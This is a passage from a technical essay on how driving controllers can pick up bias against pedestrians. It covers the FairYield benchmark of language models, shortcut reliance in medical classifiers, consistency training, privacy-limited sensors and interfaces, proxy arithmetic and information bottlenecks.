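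Each group had only three men, so an individual's bearing could account for part of the difference. NITC, the transport research institute that funded the study, says others have since replicated it elsewhere. The first car to arrive stopped for 55.6 per cent of the White men and 48.8 per cent of the Black men, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in 88 crossings. Most of the extra waiting came after the first car, perhaps because drivers followed the example of the car in front. An engineer who checked a few hundred single decisions in a set of training drives could easily miss a gap of seven points, but a network trained on millions of them might learn it.

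If a network learns from drivers like these, the usual remedies for causal confusion do not help, because race would be one of the real causes of the drivers' actions. A method that asked the drivers what to do in various situations, to find out what they were reacting to, would correctly identify race as a cause and keep it.

### FairYield

Nobody seems to have measured whether driverless cars have picked up such habits from recorded drives. The available evidence concerns language models, which learn from human text and which some researchers now propose as a source of "common sense" for driving. In September 2026, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested these models with FairYield, a benchmark they present in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*.

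The researchers hand-picked 3,346 street photographs from three public driving collections, each showing a single pedestrian close to the car who began to cross in the next frame. They used a vision-language model to generate a short description of each scene, then deleted mentions of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that revealed the need to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They made copies of these that differed only in the pedestrian's stated gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, or in gender combined with another attribute. Given a scenario, each language model output a decision on whether the car should stop.

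This is a direct test of reliance, since nothing changes except the attribute. The right answer was to stop in every case. Three of the four models nearly always did, and the fourth, Qwen-3, did not:

| Model | Typical stop rate | Differences by description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (8 billion parameters) | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender given; 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for every other disability description |
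| Mistral (7 billion) | Nearly 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower with no gender given |
| GPT-4o | Nearly 100% | About half a point; lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones |

With thousands of scenarios per description, even tiny differences are statistically significant, and GPT-4o's half-point difference has little practical importance. Qwen-3's differences are of practical concern. A car that stops for 61 per cent of women who are about to walk in front of it is unsafe for everyone, and more dangerous to some pedestrians than to others.

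Mentioning a pedestrian's gender also adds a detail to the text, and even an irrelevant detail may make a small model less likely to stop. This could explain part of the gap between 61 and 92 per cent. Copies that mentioned the pedestrian's coat colour instead would have shown how much. The added detail cannot explain all of the gap, because Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men.

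The results for disability are the most consistent across models and perhaps the hardest to interpret. All four models stopped least readily, or close to it, for a pedestrian described as paralysed. The scenarios came from photographs of people starting to cross, so the models may have treated "paralysed" as a contradiction, or as a sign that the person would not get far. Human drivers seem to behave differently. Goddard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who carried a cane. If so, the models did not learn this pattern from drivers, though they may have learned it from other writing about disability.

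Disability also differs from ethnicity in that a car may have good reason to detect it. A blind pedestrian, for example, cannot see the car coming. Removing the white cane from the controller's input would prevent it from yielding less often to blind pedestrians, but also from taking extra care around them.

#### The test on photographs

Photographs are harder to edit than sentences, so the researchers used a weaker method, which they call a self-consistency test, for models that take images. They showed each model the 23,812 photographs from which they had drawn the text scenarios. They asked whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. When the model answered yes to both, they asked whether the car should stop. Separately, they asked the model to guess the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They then compared the model's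 stopping decisions across the groups it had guessed.

| Model | Median stop rate | A statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black and Southeast Asian pedestrians, 10% for White, East Asian and Hispanic |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

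According to the paper's title, models can inherit human drivers' biases, and Qwen-2.5-VL does fit the Portland pattern. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, stopping twice as often for pedestrians it classified as Black as for those it classified as White. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men, while the text model Qwen-3 stopped less often for women. The models clearly respond to these attributes, or to something correlated with them, but the direction of the bias looks closer to arbitrary than to a copy of human prejudice. This is hardly better for a designer, because knowing about human bias would not help predict a model's.

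The low stop rates are another reason for caution. The models mostly decided against stopping right after confirming that the car needed to stop. Models this unreliable would not be used to drive a car, and a better one might have different biases or none. The photographs also differ in much more than the pedestrian. If a model tends to label people standing in shadow as dark-skinned, and tends not to stop when the picture is dark, the test will show a skin-tone gap that is caused by lighting. The researchers acknowledge that the scene may influence the results and that this test is less robust than the one on text.

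The whole benchmark has other limits. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, a size the researchers chose partly because a car would have to run the model on board. All of the tested models are well behind those of late 2026. They made each decision from one still picture or one paragraph, not in a moving car. The photograph test excluded GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's demographics. That safeguard protects pedestrians from being classified, but it also prevents an auditor from checking whether the model treats them equally.

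The results mildly support restricting inputs. On average, the models stopped more often when the description gave no demographic information or when they could not guess it, and Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out such information before the model decides. They did not test this, and Mistral would have done slightly worse. The scene descriptions did contain information to filter out, since the model that wrote them mentioned gender 258 times despite instructions to refer to the person only as "pedestrian".

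### When a controller uses what its features encode

In FairYield's text test, the model reads the attribute in plain words. A controller that works from camera features gets it as a less obvious pattern among many, which it may or may not use. Sharma's medical paper *Shortcut or Overlap?* (November 2026) gives the clearest account of what determines whether a model uses such a pattern.

Sharma studied simple classifiers that use an encoder's features to diagnose diseases, including glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. To measure how much a classifier depended on age and sex, he removed a direction for each from every patient's features and trained the classifier again. The "age direction" was the difference between the average features of patients aged 60 or over and those of younger patients, and he computed the sex direction the same way. If the classifier's AUROC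 fell, it had been using information in those directions.

Deleting the age direction reduced diagnostic performance in all 12 combinations of encoder and disease that Sharma tried, but this alone does not prove that the classifiers were using age as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so deleting the age direction could also delete signs of disease. To find out which explanation was right, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of nearly the same age and, where the numbers allowed, the same sex. Age no longer helps with the diagnosis among such pairs, so if deleting the age direction still reduces performance, it must be removing signs of disease.

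Matching nearly eliminated the harm from deleting age and sex. On PAPILA, a small collection of eye photographs, deleting them had lowered the AUROC of a classifier on DINOv2's features by 0.090. Among 79 pairs matched on age, the deletion caused no detectable loss. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching on age but vanished after matching on sex as well. So the classifiers had mostly used age and sex as shortcuts, because these helped to predict who was ill in the training data. The test can miss effects smaller than about 0.005, and a classifier can partly rebuild a deleted signal from features that correlate with it.

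Another experiment helps explain why a classifier can depend heavily on age even when its encoder reveals little about it. Sharma kept the encoder and the glaucoma patients fixed and changed only the healthy people used for comparison. With healthy people drawn at random, the glaucoma patients were 5.3 years older on average, and deleting age and sex reduced the performance of a classifier on the retinal encoder RETFound by 0.030. With younger healthy people, the age gap was 9.3 years and the reduction grew to 0.058. For DINOv2, it grew from 0.016 to 0.037. The encoders computed the same features in both cases, but the classifiers relied more on age because it had become a better predictor of glaucoma.

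Whether an attribute is encoded depends on the features, but whether a planner relies on it also depends on the planner's training data. A planner trained in a city where ethnicity happens to correlate with stopping may learn to rely on ethnicity, while training gives a planner that uses the same encoder no reason to do so if its data lacks that correlation. A probe of the encoder gives the same result in both cases.

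Further training can also change how much a model relies on an attribute. When Sharma adjusted the last layers of RETFound on PAPILA, the AUROC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But among people with healthy eyes, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this increase. On a larger collection where age mattered less, the same procedure improved diagnosis considerably and raised the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. Engineers would therefore need to repeat a test for reliance whenever they retrain the controller.

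Sharma retrained the classifier after each deletion, which shows how useful age was for the task but not whether a particular finished classifier would change its verdict on a particular patient. The second question matters more at a crossing, and FairYield's text test comes closer to answering it because it keeps the model fixed and changes only the description of the pedestrian.

### Training for the same action

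The same comparison can serve as a training method. Instead of hiding an attribute, engineers can leave it visible and penalise the controller whenever changing it changes the action. Let *o* be an observation of a pedestrian at the kerb and *o′* the same scene with only the pedestrian's ethnicity changed. The training error becomes

*L* = *L*<sub>imitation</sub> + *λ* ‖*π*(*o*) − *π*(*o′*)‖²

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A controller that would stop with probability 0.9 in one picture and 0.6 in the other pays *λ* × 0.09. The imitation term has to stay, because a controller that always did the same thing would pay no penalty at all.

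Both pictures also share one correct action, *u*, and this has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Write *m* for the average of the controller's two outputs and *δ* for half the difference between them. If the imitation term is the average squared error on the two pictures, the whole expression equals

‖*m* − *u*‖² + (1 + 4*λ*) ‖*δ*‖²

So even with *λ* at zero, training on the pair already penalises disagreement. The consistency penalty only gives it more weight.

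This also suggests how the method would handle a biased expert. If every recorded scene appears in both versions with the same action attached, ethnicity no longer predicts the action, even if it predicted what the human drivers did. The controller would learn a blend of how the drivers treated each group. It would then treat the groups equally, but not necessarily well, because the blend includes the times the drivers failed to stop.

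Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested the idea on robot arms, using camera position instead of a demographic attribute. A robot should make the same movement wherever the camera is, but robots trained with a fixed camera often fail when someone moves it. The researchers reset a simulator to 338,575 moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each from the usual camera position and another. Their robot builds a movement by refining random numbers in small steps, so they applied the penalty to the direction of each step rather than to the finished movement.

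| Training | Success with the camera moved |
|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 16.8% |
| Paired pictures, no penalty | 79.8% |
| Paired pictures with penalty | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 25.8% |

The penalty helped without reducing success when the camera was in its usual place, but most of the improvement came from having the pairs, as expected from the algebra. In preliminary runs, a penalty five times as strong did worse, at 68.1 per cent compared with 80.9.

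In the mismatched pairs, the two pictures showed different moments and called for different actions. The researchers kept the correct action for each picture but computed the penalty between them. This pushed the robot towards one average movement for everything, and its success rate fell from 94.2 to 50.8 per cent even with the camera in its usual position.

They placed the penalty on actions because, even when features in the middle of a network nearly match, a later layer can magnify the small remaining difference and make the actions differ. When they tried matching features instead, they found no reliable gain. Again, what a network encodes can differ from what it relies on, which here is a reason to target reliance directly.

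#### Where consistency training falls short

A penalty of this kind trains a controller to ignore only the changes that appear in the pairs. In a further experiment, Huang, Wei and colleagues left some camera positions out of training. The penalty still improved the robot's performance at new distances and at new angles around the table. But when the camera was raised by 8 degrees in training and by 15 in the test, the robot did worse with the penalty than without it, in both runs. Since consistency can fail to carry over from 8 degrees to 15, there is little reason to expect training on skin tone to carry over to religion. The penalty also doesn't remove proxies, so a controller that ignores skin tone may still respond to clothing or neighbourhood.

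Even for an attribute that the training pairs vary, the consistency penalty only reduces differences in the controller's behavior on average, whereas withholding the attribute completely would rule them out. But consistency training keeps information that the controller sometimes needs. Engineers could train the controller to treat pedestrians of different ethnicities alike and still slow down for a child or someone with a white cane, which it could not do if they removed all information about the person.

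The greatest practical obstacle is getting the pairs. For camera positions, the researchers could reset a simulator, and for a real robot they filmed each moment with three synchronised cameras. On the real robot, the penalty raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 attempts at camera positions the robot had never seen. But cameras cannot film the same moment with a pedestrian of another ethnicity. Text is easy to alter, so a controller that reads scene descriptions could already train on pairs like FairYield's. For photographs, Yoldas and colleagues could not find scenes that matched in everything except the pedestrian's demographics, so they used the self-consistency test instead.

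A driving simulator can swap one pedestrian for another, as Theodoridis and colleagues did when they varied a single element of a scene, but a controller may behave differently towards rendered people and real ones. Image-editing software could alter real photographs instead, but it would have to leave posture, gaze, speed and distance unchanged, because a car should react to them. If the edited pedestrian leans even slightly further back from the kerb, a penalty for responding differently to the two images would train the controller to ignore a sign that someone is about to cross.

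## Leaving attributes out at the sensor or the interface

Consistency training keeps an attribute in the controller's input and relies on training to make the controller ignore it. Designers can also leave the attribute out by hand. They choose a sensor that doesn't measure it, or an interface that has no field for it, and then no learned component has to forget anything. (Learned compression, in which a network works out what to drop, gives up this advantage.)

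Leaving an attribute out at the sensor protects against theft and capability creep better than leaving it out at the interface, though the choice makes no difference to the controller. Someone who breaks into a car's perception module gets everything the cameras recorded, however narrow the interface behind it. An engineer can also widen an interface with a software update, but can't raise a camera's resolution that way.

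### Following a panda without giving it away

In 2008 the roboticist Jason O'Kane posed a simple version of the sensor problem, which *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems* (Zhang and Shell, 2018) quotes and extends. A robot follows a giant panda through a nature reserve and reports the panda's approximate position so that a base station can look after the animal. Poachers want the exact position, and in the worst case they have all the data the robot collects, though they can't steer the robot. Blurring the data afterwards doesn't protect the panda, because the poachers may have tampered with the software that does the blurring. The robot therefore has to avoid ever measuring the position too precisely.

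O'Kane's sensor outputs only two bits. Its infrared detectors show which of the four quadrants around the robot contains the panda, but not how far away the panda is. The robot combines these readings with the panda's top speed to work out a region that must contain the panda. This region must always fit inside a large disc to be useful and always contain a smaller one to protect the panda. The robot controls the region's size by choosing where to stand, since a reading taken from the middle of the region rules out much more of it than one taken from far outside.

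Zhang and Shell asked when any strategy at all can meet both requirements forever. They simplified the problem by putting the panda on a line, where the region becomes an interval of length *ℓ*. Between readings the panda can move up to *δ*/2 in either direction, so the interval grows to *ℓ* + *δ*. The robot then places up to *c* cut points and learns which piece contains the panda. Zhang and Shell prove that only equal pieces need considering, because with unequal ones the panda might turn up in whichever piece is worst. Cutting the interval into *i* pieces gives a new length of

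(*ℓ* + *δ*) / *i*

and the robot has to keep this between a privacy limit *r<sub>p</sub>* and a tracking limit *r<sub>t</sub>*.

Suppose the base station needs an interval of at most 120 metres, the poachers must never get one shorter than 50, and the robot has a single cut point. If the interval grows by 100 metres between readings, the robot can halve it every time. An interval of 80 metres grows to 180 and shrinks to 90, then grows to 190 and shrinks to 95, and so on towards 100. If the panda is faster and the interval grows by 150 metres, the same strategy turns 80 metres into 115 and then 132.5, which is too wide for the base station.

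Tracking a slow panda while protecting its privacy can also be impossible, which is more surprising. Suppose the robot's estimate of the panda's position is an interval that must be no longer than 150 metres (the tracking limit) and no shorter than 100 metres (the privacy limit), and that it grows by 10 metres at each step without a reading. Starting from 120 metres, the robot can skip three readings while the interval grows to 150. After the next step the interval is 160 metres long, which is too vague, but halving it gives 80, which is too precise. More cut points only make the pieces smaller. An interval between 100 and 150 metres would satisfy both limits, but no strategy can keep it in that range. When the growth is no larger than the privacy limit, a strategy exists from every permitted starting point only if the tracking limit is at least twice the privacy limit.

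In some cases the answer depends on what the robot knows at the start. One of Zhang and Shell's examples has a privacy limit of 76, a tracking limit of 101.3, growth of 227 and four cut points. A robot that starts with an interval of 95 can continue forever, but one that starts with 96 has no permissible choice at its third reading. If the poachers don't know the starting interval, the robot can avoid this problem by deliberately forgetting some of what it knew.

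A better sensor does not remove these limits. Zhang and Shell prove that some combinations are impossible for any number of cut points, and that impossible cases also exist in the plane, where O'Kane's robot works. They add that a sensor with eight sectors instead of four would make privacy harder to maintain, because the robot would have trouble finding a position where it doesn't learn too much.

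The crossing is easier in one respect, because a car needs a pedestrian's position but not their ethnicity, whereas the panda's carers and the poachers want the same quantity at different levels of precision. Still, the panda problem shows that two reasonable limits on information can be impossible to meet together, and that designers can sometimes find this out on paper before they build anything.

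Sometimes a task requires the fact that the designer would like to withhold. Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, describe a robot that inspects a nuclear site. Where it must take its measurement depends on which of two types of reactor the site has, and the type is secret. A robot barred from learning the type cannot do the inspection. They therefore let the robot learn the secret but restrict what its actions and reports reveal to observers. This protects the secret from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the robot's own controller from acting on it. Similarly, a car can't take extra care around a white cane unless its controller receives information about the cane.

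### How little a driving controller can manage with

At the interface, designers must choose which categories of thing to include in the controller's input. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) tested this choice in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network coloured each camera image by category. A second network learned to drive by imitating about ten hours of the simulator's autopilot. It received the coloured image, the car's speed and a navigation command, such as which way to turn at the next junction, but not the original image. The researchers trained the networks separately, so training did not reward the first for passing extra information to the second.

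Their best-known comparison is between a detailed interface, with 14 categories and exact outlines, and a crude one. The crude one kept only road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and green lights, and showed the last four as plain rectangles. The controller succeeded if it reached the destination in time without a collision, in a town and weather it had not encountered in training.

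| Interface | Labelled images | Estimated labelling time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 categories, exact outlines | 6,400 | 7,500 hours | 50% |
| 6 categories, rectangles for objects | 1,600 | 50 hours | 58% |

The two systems differ in the number of images and the style of labelling as well as in the categories, so the eight points are not the effect of dropping categories alone. In other runs with the same images and exact outlines, six categories did as well as 14 or better. Switching from outlines to rectangles then helped in traffic. Rectangles also reveal fewer unneeded attributes, because they show only a pedestrian's height and width, while an outline can show build or a skirt.

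The crude interface also did better than unrestricted input. A controller that Behl and colleagues trained on the raw images succeeded in 25.6 per cent of drives on average over five training runs, compared with 58 per cent for the crude interface. The raw-image method's original developers had a much better version, but it still did somewhat worse than the crude interface. A likely reason, which also explains causal confusion, is that a controller that sees fewer irrelevant details has fewer accidental correlations to learn.

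However, a designer can easily remove too much. When Behl and colleagues merged lane markings into the road category, leaving five categories, success fell from 67 to 29 per cent, even though the simulator supplied perfect labels. An older system that reduced each image to six hand-chosen numbers did worse still, completing 14 per cent of drives in ordinary traffic in the unfamiliar weather, compared with 71 per cent for the crude interface. Its hand-written controller may be part of the reason. Someone guessing in advance which categories were dispensable might well have kept buildings and dropped lane markings.

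These results are now mostly of historical interest. The simulated drives did not test whether a controller could interpret a pedestrian's hesitation or a police officer's gesture, and companies have since moved towards learned embeddings or networks with no hand-designed interface. But the old finding is consistent with the newer one from Waymo's MoST, where boxes alone were nearly enough to represent road users.

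### Cameras that record less

*To image, or not to image* (2022) points out that if software hides faces or documents only after the camera has recorded them, an attacker can strike just after the camera has turned the light into digital data. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes such software for a robot's video, with a calculated probability of 0.81 that it keeps the private objects hidden throughout one complete operation. That leaves nearly a one in five chance that it fails to hide something. A camera that never records the private detail avoids this risk.

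*Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels* (Klotz and Nayar, 2025) presents the most extreme design. Each "pixel" of its camera is a light detector that measures the total light passing through a printed mask. Training fits the mask's pattern to the task. In simulation, two such pixels counted the people in a room, from zero to eight, with a typical error of 0.68 people, about as good as an ordinary camera with 4,096 pixels. A prototype with eight pixels estimated the speed of traffic to within about 2.3 miles per hour.

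Klotz and Nayar tested what else such a camera reveals by training a network to recognise 100 faces from 16 pixels designed for counting people. The network was right 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. They don't claim to guarantee privacy, and they did not test for broader attributes such as sex. They also expect the savings to shrink for harder tasks, and tracking a pedestrian who is about to step off a kerb is much harder than counting people.

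#### Low resolution and depth

A less drastic option is an ordinary colour camera with very few pixels. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bonn trained a network to label indoor scenes from images of 16 by 16 pixels. It scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, compared with 0.42 for the best network with full-size images. Networks trained on full-size images and given the tiny ones scored below 0.08, so anyone who restricts a camera also has to retrain the network that uses its images.

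They also used an AI model to inspect 130 images of faces, bank cards, passports and private chats. At 16 by 16 pixels, the model classified none of the private content as readable. But when asked only whether an image contained anything private, it still flagged about half of them. The outline of a bank card, for example, was enough. Low resolution removed the content but left the shape, and some shapes, such as a headscarf, can themselves be sensitive.

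Using depth cameras, which record distance instead of colour, lowers performance much less. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same laboratory, compares several inputs. Its scores again measure overlap, this time out of 100.

| Input | Familiar type of data | New collection, no retraining |
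|---|---|---|
| Full colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Depth only | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| 16 × 12 colour only | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| Depth and 16 × 12 colour | 72.2 | 41.2 |

On familiar data, restricting the input to depth with a trace of colour does not seem to lower the score. However, the top and bottom rows come from different networks, and the network in the top row scored only 50.7 when the researchers retrained it on the restricted input. The restricted system is also 9.4 points behind on the new collection. Cars drive on unfamiliar streets all the time, so I would give the right-hand column more weight.

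The leakage test was narrow. Software read 331 of 384 pieces of text exactly from full-colour images and none from depth or tiny colour images. An AI model named hair colour, eye colour and the presence of glasses with 95.0 per cent accuracy from full colour and 0.0 per cent from either restricted input. Guesses about glasses would often be right, so the model probably scored zero because it declined to answer. A general-purpose model that can't interpret a depth image is also a weaker attacker than a network trained for the purpose.

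The test also didn't cover build, gait or clothing, which a depth camera ought to capture well. A depth image of 640 by 480 pixels hides skin tone but shows height, body shape and the outline of a coat or headscarf. Several frames together show how the person walks. Even low resolution may not hide movement, because earlier researchers recognised people's activities in video of 16 by 12 pixels. A controller at a crossing needs some of this information, since people's posture and movement show that they are about to cross. The designer can't set the sensor to record a person's lean towards the road without also recording their build.

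The resolution people accept also depends on distance. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 149 people. Most were content with 32 by 32 pixels when a robot was more than three metres from something private, but wanted 16 by 16 or even 8 by 8 once it was within half a metre. The survey measured what people find acceptable, not what an attacker could recover, but lowering the resolution at close range makes sense because a nearby face fills more of the picture. This is awkward for a car, because the pedestrian the camera reveals most about is usually the nearest one, whom the car most needs to see well.

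#### Blurred faces

A lens can also blur faces before the sensor records them. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), early designs put the image slightly out of focus so that each face could belong to any of several people. But *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024) warns that an attacker may be able to reverse simple defocus. Newer designs shape the lens and train the software together, for example to remove facial landmarks while keeping a person's pose. Some change the optics at random for each picture to make reversal harder.

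Blurring is less useful if someone may need the original image later, say to investigate a crash. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (Lian, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a camera with fixed optics can't offer both privacy and recovery, because anyone who has the image can recover the same details as the investigator. The paper proposes a camera whose physical settings vary and serve as part of the key for recovering the original.

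Blurring faces probably does little to stop the car from detecting pedestrians at the crossing, because a body is much larger than a face. It could interfere more with predicting what they will do, since a blurred face no longer shows where the person is looking. A fair test would therefore have to score the car on people who are deciding whether to cross. Blurring faces also leaves build, gait and clothing almost unchanged in the image.

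### When a permitted input gives the attribute away

A proxy is a permitted input that correlates with a withheld attribute and can stand in for it. Examples include clothing, build and the height field in Waymo's object list.

Suppose a controller learns from a driver who yields to 80 per cent of pedestrians in group A and 60 per cent in group B. The driver reacts only to the group, and the groups are the same size. Engineers delete the group label from the recordings, but the controller can still see which of two styles of clothing each person wears, and the style matches the group 90 per cent of the time. The controller learns to yield to each style as often as the driver did.

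Of the people wearing the style typical of group A, 90 per cent belong to A and 10 per cent to B, so the driver yielded to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent of them. For the style typical of group B, the rate was 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62 per cent. The controller copies these two rates. Since 90 per cent of group A wear the first style and 10 per cent the second, it yields to 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 62 = 76.4 per cent of group A. For group B, the rate is 63.6 per cent. Deleting the label therefore reduces the gap between the groups from 20 points to 12.8.

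The general rule follows from the same two steps. Let *q* be the share of people whose proxy matches their group, and let *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* be the driver's rates. The difference between the rates for the two styles is

[*q p<sub>A</sub>* + (1 − *q*) *p<sub>B</sub>*] − [(1 − *q*) *p<sub>A</sub>* + *q p<sub>B</sub>*] = (2*q* − 1)(*p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*)

Going back from styles to groups mixes the rates in the same proportions and multiplies the difference by 2*q* − 1 again. The remaining gap is therefore

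(2*q* − 1)² (*p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*)

| Proxy matches group (*q*) | Share of the gap that remains | Remaining gap, from 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 36% | 7.2 |
| 90% | 64% | 12.8 |
| 95% | 81% | 16.2 |
| 99% | 96% | 19.2 |

Because of the square, removing the label works much better when the remaining proxy is weak. It removes more than half of the gap only if *q* is below about 85 per cent, and more than nine tenths only if *q* is below about 66 per cent. If the label is useless for driving, deleting it does no harm and is worth doing at any *q* below 100 per cent. If deleting it reduces performance, as when the restricted cameras lost 9.4 points on new scenes, the loss isn't worth accepting when a strong proxy remains. The designer would do better to target the proxy or change the recordings.

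Proxies also reveal more in combination. One that matches the group 80 per cent of the time would leave 7.2 of the 20 points, but three such proxies, if independent, would leave 13.2. Engineers should estimate *q* by training a probe on all the permitted inputs together, because an object list with a dozen harmless-looking fields may reveal more about the group than its most suspicious field does alone.

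In the same calculation, the controller with restricted inputs still yields to 70 per cent of people overall, as the biased driver did. The rate rises by 3.6 percentage points for group B and falls by 3.6 for group A, but restricting the inputs does not teach the car to yield to the people whom the driver ignored.

All this assumes a controller that reproduces the driver's rates. If the rates were 78 and 62 per cent, a controller that always takes the more likely action would instead yield to everyone, and the gap would vanish. But in the Portland experiment the first car stopped for 55.6 per cent of the White men and 48.8 per cent of the Black men. If those were the true rates, and a proxy matched race 90 per cent of the time, the driver would stop for 54.9 per cent of pedestrians with one value of the proxy and 49.5 per cent of those with the other. Only the first rate is above one half,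 so the controller would stop for 90 per cent of White pedestrians and 10 per cent of Black ones. If the proxy matched race less than about 82 per cent of the time, both rates would be above one half and the controller would stop for everyone. A real controller has other inputs, such as speed and distance, which would make the switch less abrupt. Still, a seven-point gap in the recordings could become much larger on the road, even with no group label in the controller's input.

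## Learned bottlenecks between perception and control

Someone who designs an interface by hand has to guess which details the controller can do without, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce performance. Behl and colleagues' controller succeeded less than half as often when lane markings were removed from its input. With a learned bottleneck, engineers put a channel of limited capacity between the perception module and the controller, and the network learns during training what to send through it. Measuring that capacity requires a unit of information.

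### Counting information in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, and picking out one of *n* takes log₂ *n*. When the odds are uneven, the answer gives less information. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the answer to "child or adult?" gives 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually "adult".

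The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. It is zero when the two are unrelated. In the proxy example, clothing style matches a pedestrian's group 90 per cent of the time. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the group and has 0.47 bits left after seeing the clothing, so the clothing carries 0.53 bits of information about the group.

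If a network computes *Z* from an image *X* alone, *Z* contains at most as much information about any target *Y* as the image does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, describes this rule, which is called the data processing inequality. By the same rule, if a controller receives only *Z*, its actions can't contain more information about a pedestrian's ethnicity than *Z* does, however large the controller is. A failed probe doesn't give the same assurance, because a larger controller might still extract information that the probe missed.

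### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this into a training goal. Let *X* be the camera image, *Y* the action an expert took and *Z* the message that reaches the controller. The network should choose *Z* to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *X*)

The first term rewards information about the action, and the second penalizes each bit taken from the image, with weight *β*. When *β* is zero, *Z* can copy the whole image without penalty. If *β* is very large, *Z* is the same for every image, and the controller has to drive without any visual information.

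The designer of a bottleneck has to name the task but not the attributes to remove. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, contrast this with an earlier method in which the user had to specify the sensitive parts of the input. A hospital could use a bottleneck to remove information about race from X-rays without knowing that X-rays reveal it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the bottleneck is closer to permission than to exclusion. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, is formally closer to least privilege.

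### A price on information about the state

A robot often has no expert's action to predict, only a cost to keep low, such as the distance by which it misses a target. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, therefore replaced the prediction term with the expected cost. The state *x<sub>t</sub>* lists the physical facts at time *t*, such as positions and velocities. An encoder turns it into "task-relevant variables" *z<sub>t</sub>*, and the controller chooses its action from these alone. With *c<sub>t</sub>* for the cost at each step, the method minimises

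Σ<sub>t</sub> ( E[*c<sub>t</sub>*] + *β* *I*(*x<sub>t</sub>*; *z<sub>t</sub>*) )

Here *β* is the weight on each bit, in units of cost (Pacelli and Majumdar write it as 1/*β*). They note that this is, strictly speaking, a rate-distortion problem, the older question of how far one can compress a signal for a given loss of quality.

The method is modeled on how people catch a ball. Fielders adjust their running speed to keep the ball at a constant angle in their view, which brings them to the right place. This angle is easy to measure, so they don't have to estimate harder quantities such as the ball's speed and the wind to calculate where it will land. Similarly, the method produced a controller for a simulated one-legged runner that needed one variable instead of the four in the runner's state.

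Penalizing a controller for using information also changes what the robot does. In one test, a robot on a row of five squares had to reach the middle one without entering lava at the right-hand end, using a sensor that reported the correct square only half the time. The penalized controller hardly needed the sensor because it moved the robot left three times, which put it against the wall wherever it had started, and then right twice.

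#### Catching a ball

The 2018 method needed equations for the robot's motion and its sensors, and nobody has such equations for camera images. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) replaced the equations with learning by trial and error. In the paper's simulation, someone throws a ball from eight metres away, and a robot that moves along a line has 25 time steps to get under it. The robot receives 64-by-64-pixel colour images with a red brick wall in the background, and its encoder reduces them to eight task-relevant variables.

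A controller was first trained in the ordinary way, then trained further with the penalty added. The original and the retrained controller were both tested on noisy images and seven unfamiliar walls. The figures are average distances from the ball when it landed.

| Test | Ordinary training | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Strongest image noise | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
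| Wall 3 | 1.39 m | 0.26 m |
| Wall 1 | 1.83 m | 1.23 m |
| Wall 7 (reddish, like the training wall) | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |

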